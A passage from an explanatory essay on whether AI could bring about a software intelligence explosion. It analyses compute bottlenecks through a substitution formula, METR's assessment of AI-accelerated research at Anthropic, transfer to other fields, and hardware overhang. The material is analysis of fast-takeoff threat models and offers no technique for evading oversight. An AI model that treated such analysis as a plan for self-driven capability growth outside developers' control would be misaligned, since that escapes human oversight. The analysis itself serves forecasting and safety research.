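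Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that growth rate differ by an order of magnitude. So if the model is right, the greatest uncertainty is how much more work developers can get from the same chips, not whether AI will learn to do new kinds of research.

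### Limited compute for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use chips. Tadepalli's model leaves this out. Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a formula that, when both count equally, is

Y = [½ · K^ρ + ½ · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In this case Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, and all three start at 1. The parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other, and if it is negative, neither can do so completely. If K then stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 this is (½)^(−5) = 2⁵ = 32, so even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not make progress more than 32 times as fast.

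| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.4 | 2.4 times as fast | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

A limit on the pace of progress would also end the acceleration, because as ideas get harder to find, even very fast progress slows unless the developer adds hardware. Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), calls such a limit one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. It puts economists' estimates of ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap the speed-up at between 2 and 100 times.

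Davidson gives several reasons why AI research may be less constrained. The estimates come from other parts of the economy, such as manufacturing, where the ratio of labour to capital typically varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would increase that ratio by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a small survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Over longer periods, ρ seems to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms find new ways to use whatever they have in abundance, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise research in days.

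He also argues that experiments, rather than chips, are the scarce input. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic may answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative. But training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so developers can run fewer such experiments than they could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving.

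Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. If so, limited compute would do little to slow an explosion until research labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute will at some point grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

The available data do not settle whether large experiments are essential. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) analysed AI companies' use of labour and compute with two models. Labour could readily replace compute in the basic model, but hardly at all in the model that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments. If labour cannot replace compute, the formula's maximum speed-up is 1, so additional researchers would make no difference without more chips.

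The history of algorithms partly supports the sceptics. Most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues studied came from the transformer and from better-balanced training data. Researchers with little compute might have missed both, because the transformer's advantage was much smaller in small models and finding the right balance took hundreds of training runs. Chan and colleagues reply that developers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that further research may improve these extrapolations.

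Limited compute may also mean that the published estimates of r are too high. Tadepalli divides the annual growth of efficiency, 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, by the growth in staff, 0.86, but companies' compute was growing too. Suppose compute for experiments grew fivefold a year, like training compute, and contributed as much to progress as staff did (the case where ρ is zero). Total research input would then have grown by about 1.23 a year instead of 0.86, and r would fall from 1.07 to about 0.75. If better software also did not reduce the compute that experiments need, only the labour half of the input would grow on fixed hardware, and the effective return would be half of that, about 0.37. These assumptions are rough, but they show that a modest role for compute could turn an accelerating process into one that slows down.

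### From AI research to other fields

The condition for acceleration involves only one skill, AI research, so a software explosion could begin without general intelligence. A critic may therefore accept that AI will become superhuman at AI research but doubt that it will improve at much else, just as AlphaGo's skill did not extend beyond Go.

Go is an imperfect comparison, because a better Go move is useful only within the game. AI research produces learning methods, and a method that needs less compute or fewer examples can also help train models in medicine or engineering. Developers would still have to do that training, with data and tests from each field. Better methods would reduce the compute or examples needed for each new skill, even if no skill improved without its own training.

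How quickly other fields followed would depend on feedback. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test a change to an algorithm, whereas biology may rely on slower and more expensive real-world evidence. They consider it possible that AI will become superhuman in narrow domains such as mathematics and computer security long before it does so generally. Takeoff would then be fast in some fields and much slower in others, which a forecast that treats intelligence as a single quantity cannot represent.

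### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR based its estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 on unusually good access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use.

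The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on METR's choices in the analysis. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' are. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

A 1.9-fold increase in overall progress implies a larger increase in the part that comes from software. If compute and algorithms each contributed half of the earlier progress, as Ho and colleagues' figures suggest, and compute's contribution stayed the same, the other half must have grown 2.8-fold. Better data or more spending on inputs other than training compute could account for some of that increase.

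Employees reported much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those who used the company's most capable internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

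Twelvefold productivity and a doubled pace may be consistent. Even with ρ = −0.2, twelve times the labour would make progress only three times as fast. Also, the productivity figure is for the newest model, while the doubled pace is an average over a year in which most of the tools were weaker.

The assessment supports one part of the takeoff argument, that AI can already speed up AI research substantially. It does not test the condition for acceleration, because Anthropic's hardware was not fixed. The pace may also have risen once, when AI learned to write most of the code, and could then level off at the higher rate. To tell this from an explosion, researchers would need to see whether each further software improvement raises the pace again, and how much of the increase remains after accounting for growth in staff and compute.

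METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This is the finding most relevant to the dispute over ρ, but outsiders cannot check it. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster. He also wrote that METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

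### A sudden gain from surplus hardware

Surplus hardware could produce a jump in intelligence without research feedback, which takes time. A hardware overhang exists when the world has far more computing power than AI developers are using, so whoever finds the right method can apply it at enormous scale almost at once. Good's step from the lizard to the baby has this form. The software stays the same, so any gain in intelligence has to come from the added computation, which makes this argument depend on the premise more heavily than any other argument for fast takeoff.

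Davidson's shortest takeoffs rely on a milder version. He writes in his companion post that developers could cross the distance in less than a year, largely by using a bigger share of the world's existing chips for one training run. If the largest run uses 1 percent of those chips, this can increase its compute at most 100-fold. Developers have the most room for such a jump if human-level AI turns out to be easy to train, because they would then reach it while their runs were still small.

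If the measured slope for language models holds, a hundredfold increase in training compute would add about 0.77 points to the capability score, less than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That is about 17 months of progress at the average rate Ho and colleagues found, and the time horizon would grow about 17-fold. This would be a large and possibly dangerous step, but a jump equal to five years of progress at that rate would take about 13 million times as much compute.

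The jump would also take time. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can last three months or more, and the Chinchilla results imply that a hundredfold increase in compute requires ten times as much data. If the new method, like the transformer, has an advantage that grows with scale, the gain could be larger than the slope implies. Developers may not notice such a method's value until they run it on far more hardware. This possibility is the best argument for a dangerous overhang, but it depends on a particular algorithm rather than on computation in general.

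A developer can instead use surplus hardware to run more copies of a model. Every large training run creates some surplus, because training a model takes far more computation than using it once. Training Chinchilla took about 6 operations per parameter for each of 1.4 trillion tokens, while generating text takes about 2 per parameter for each token. The chips that could train it in 90 days could generate 4.2 trillion tokens in the next 90, if they worked as efficiently as they did in training. That is enough for about 54,000 copies, each writing ten tokens a second, which is faster than people speak.

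Truly idle chips would also weaken the objection about experiments. With 100 times as many chips, a developer could run 100 times as many copies and give them 100 times as much compute for experiments. Both inputs to the formula would then rise 100-fold, and so would the pace, whatever the value of ρ, ignoring duplicated work. But the extra copies would be no more intelligent than the first, so they could bring about a takeoff only if the original model was already a capable researcher.
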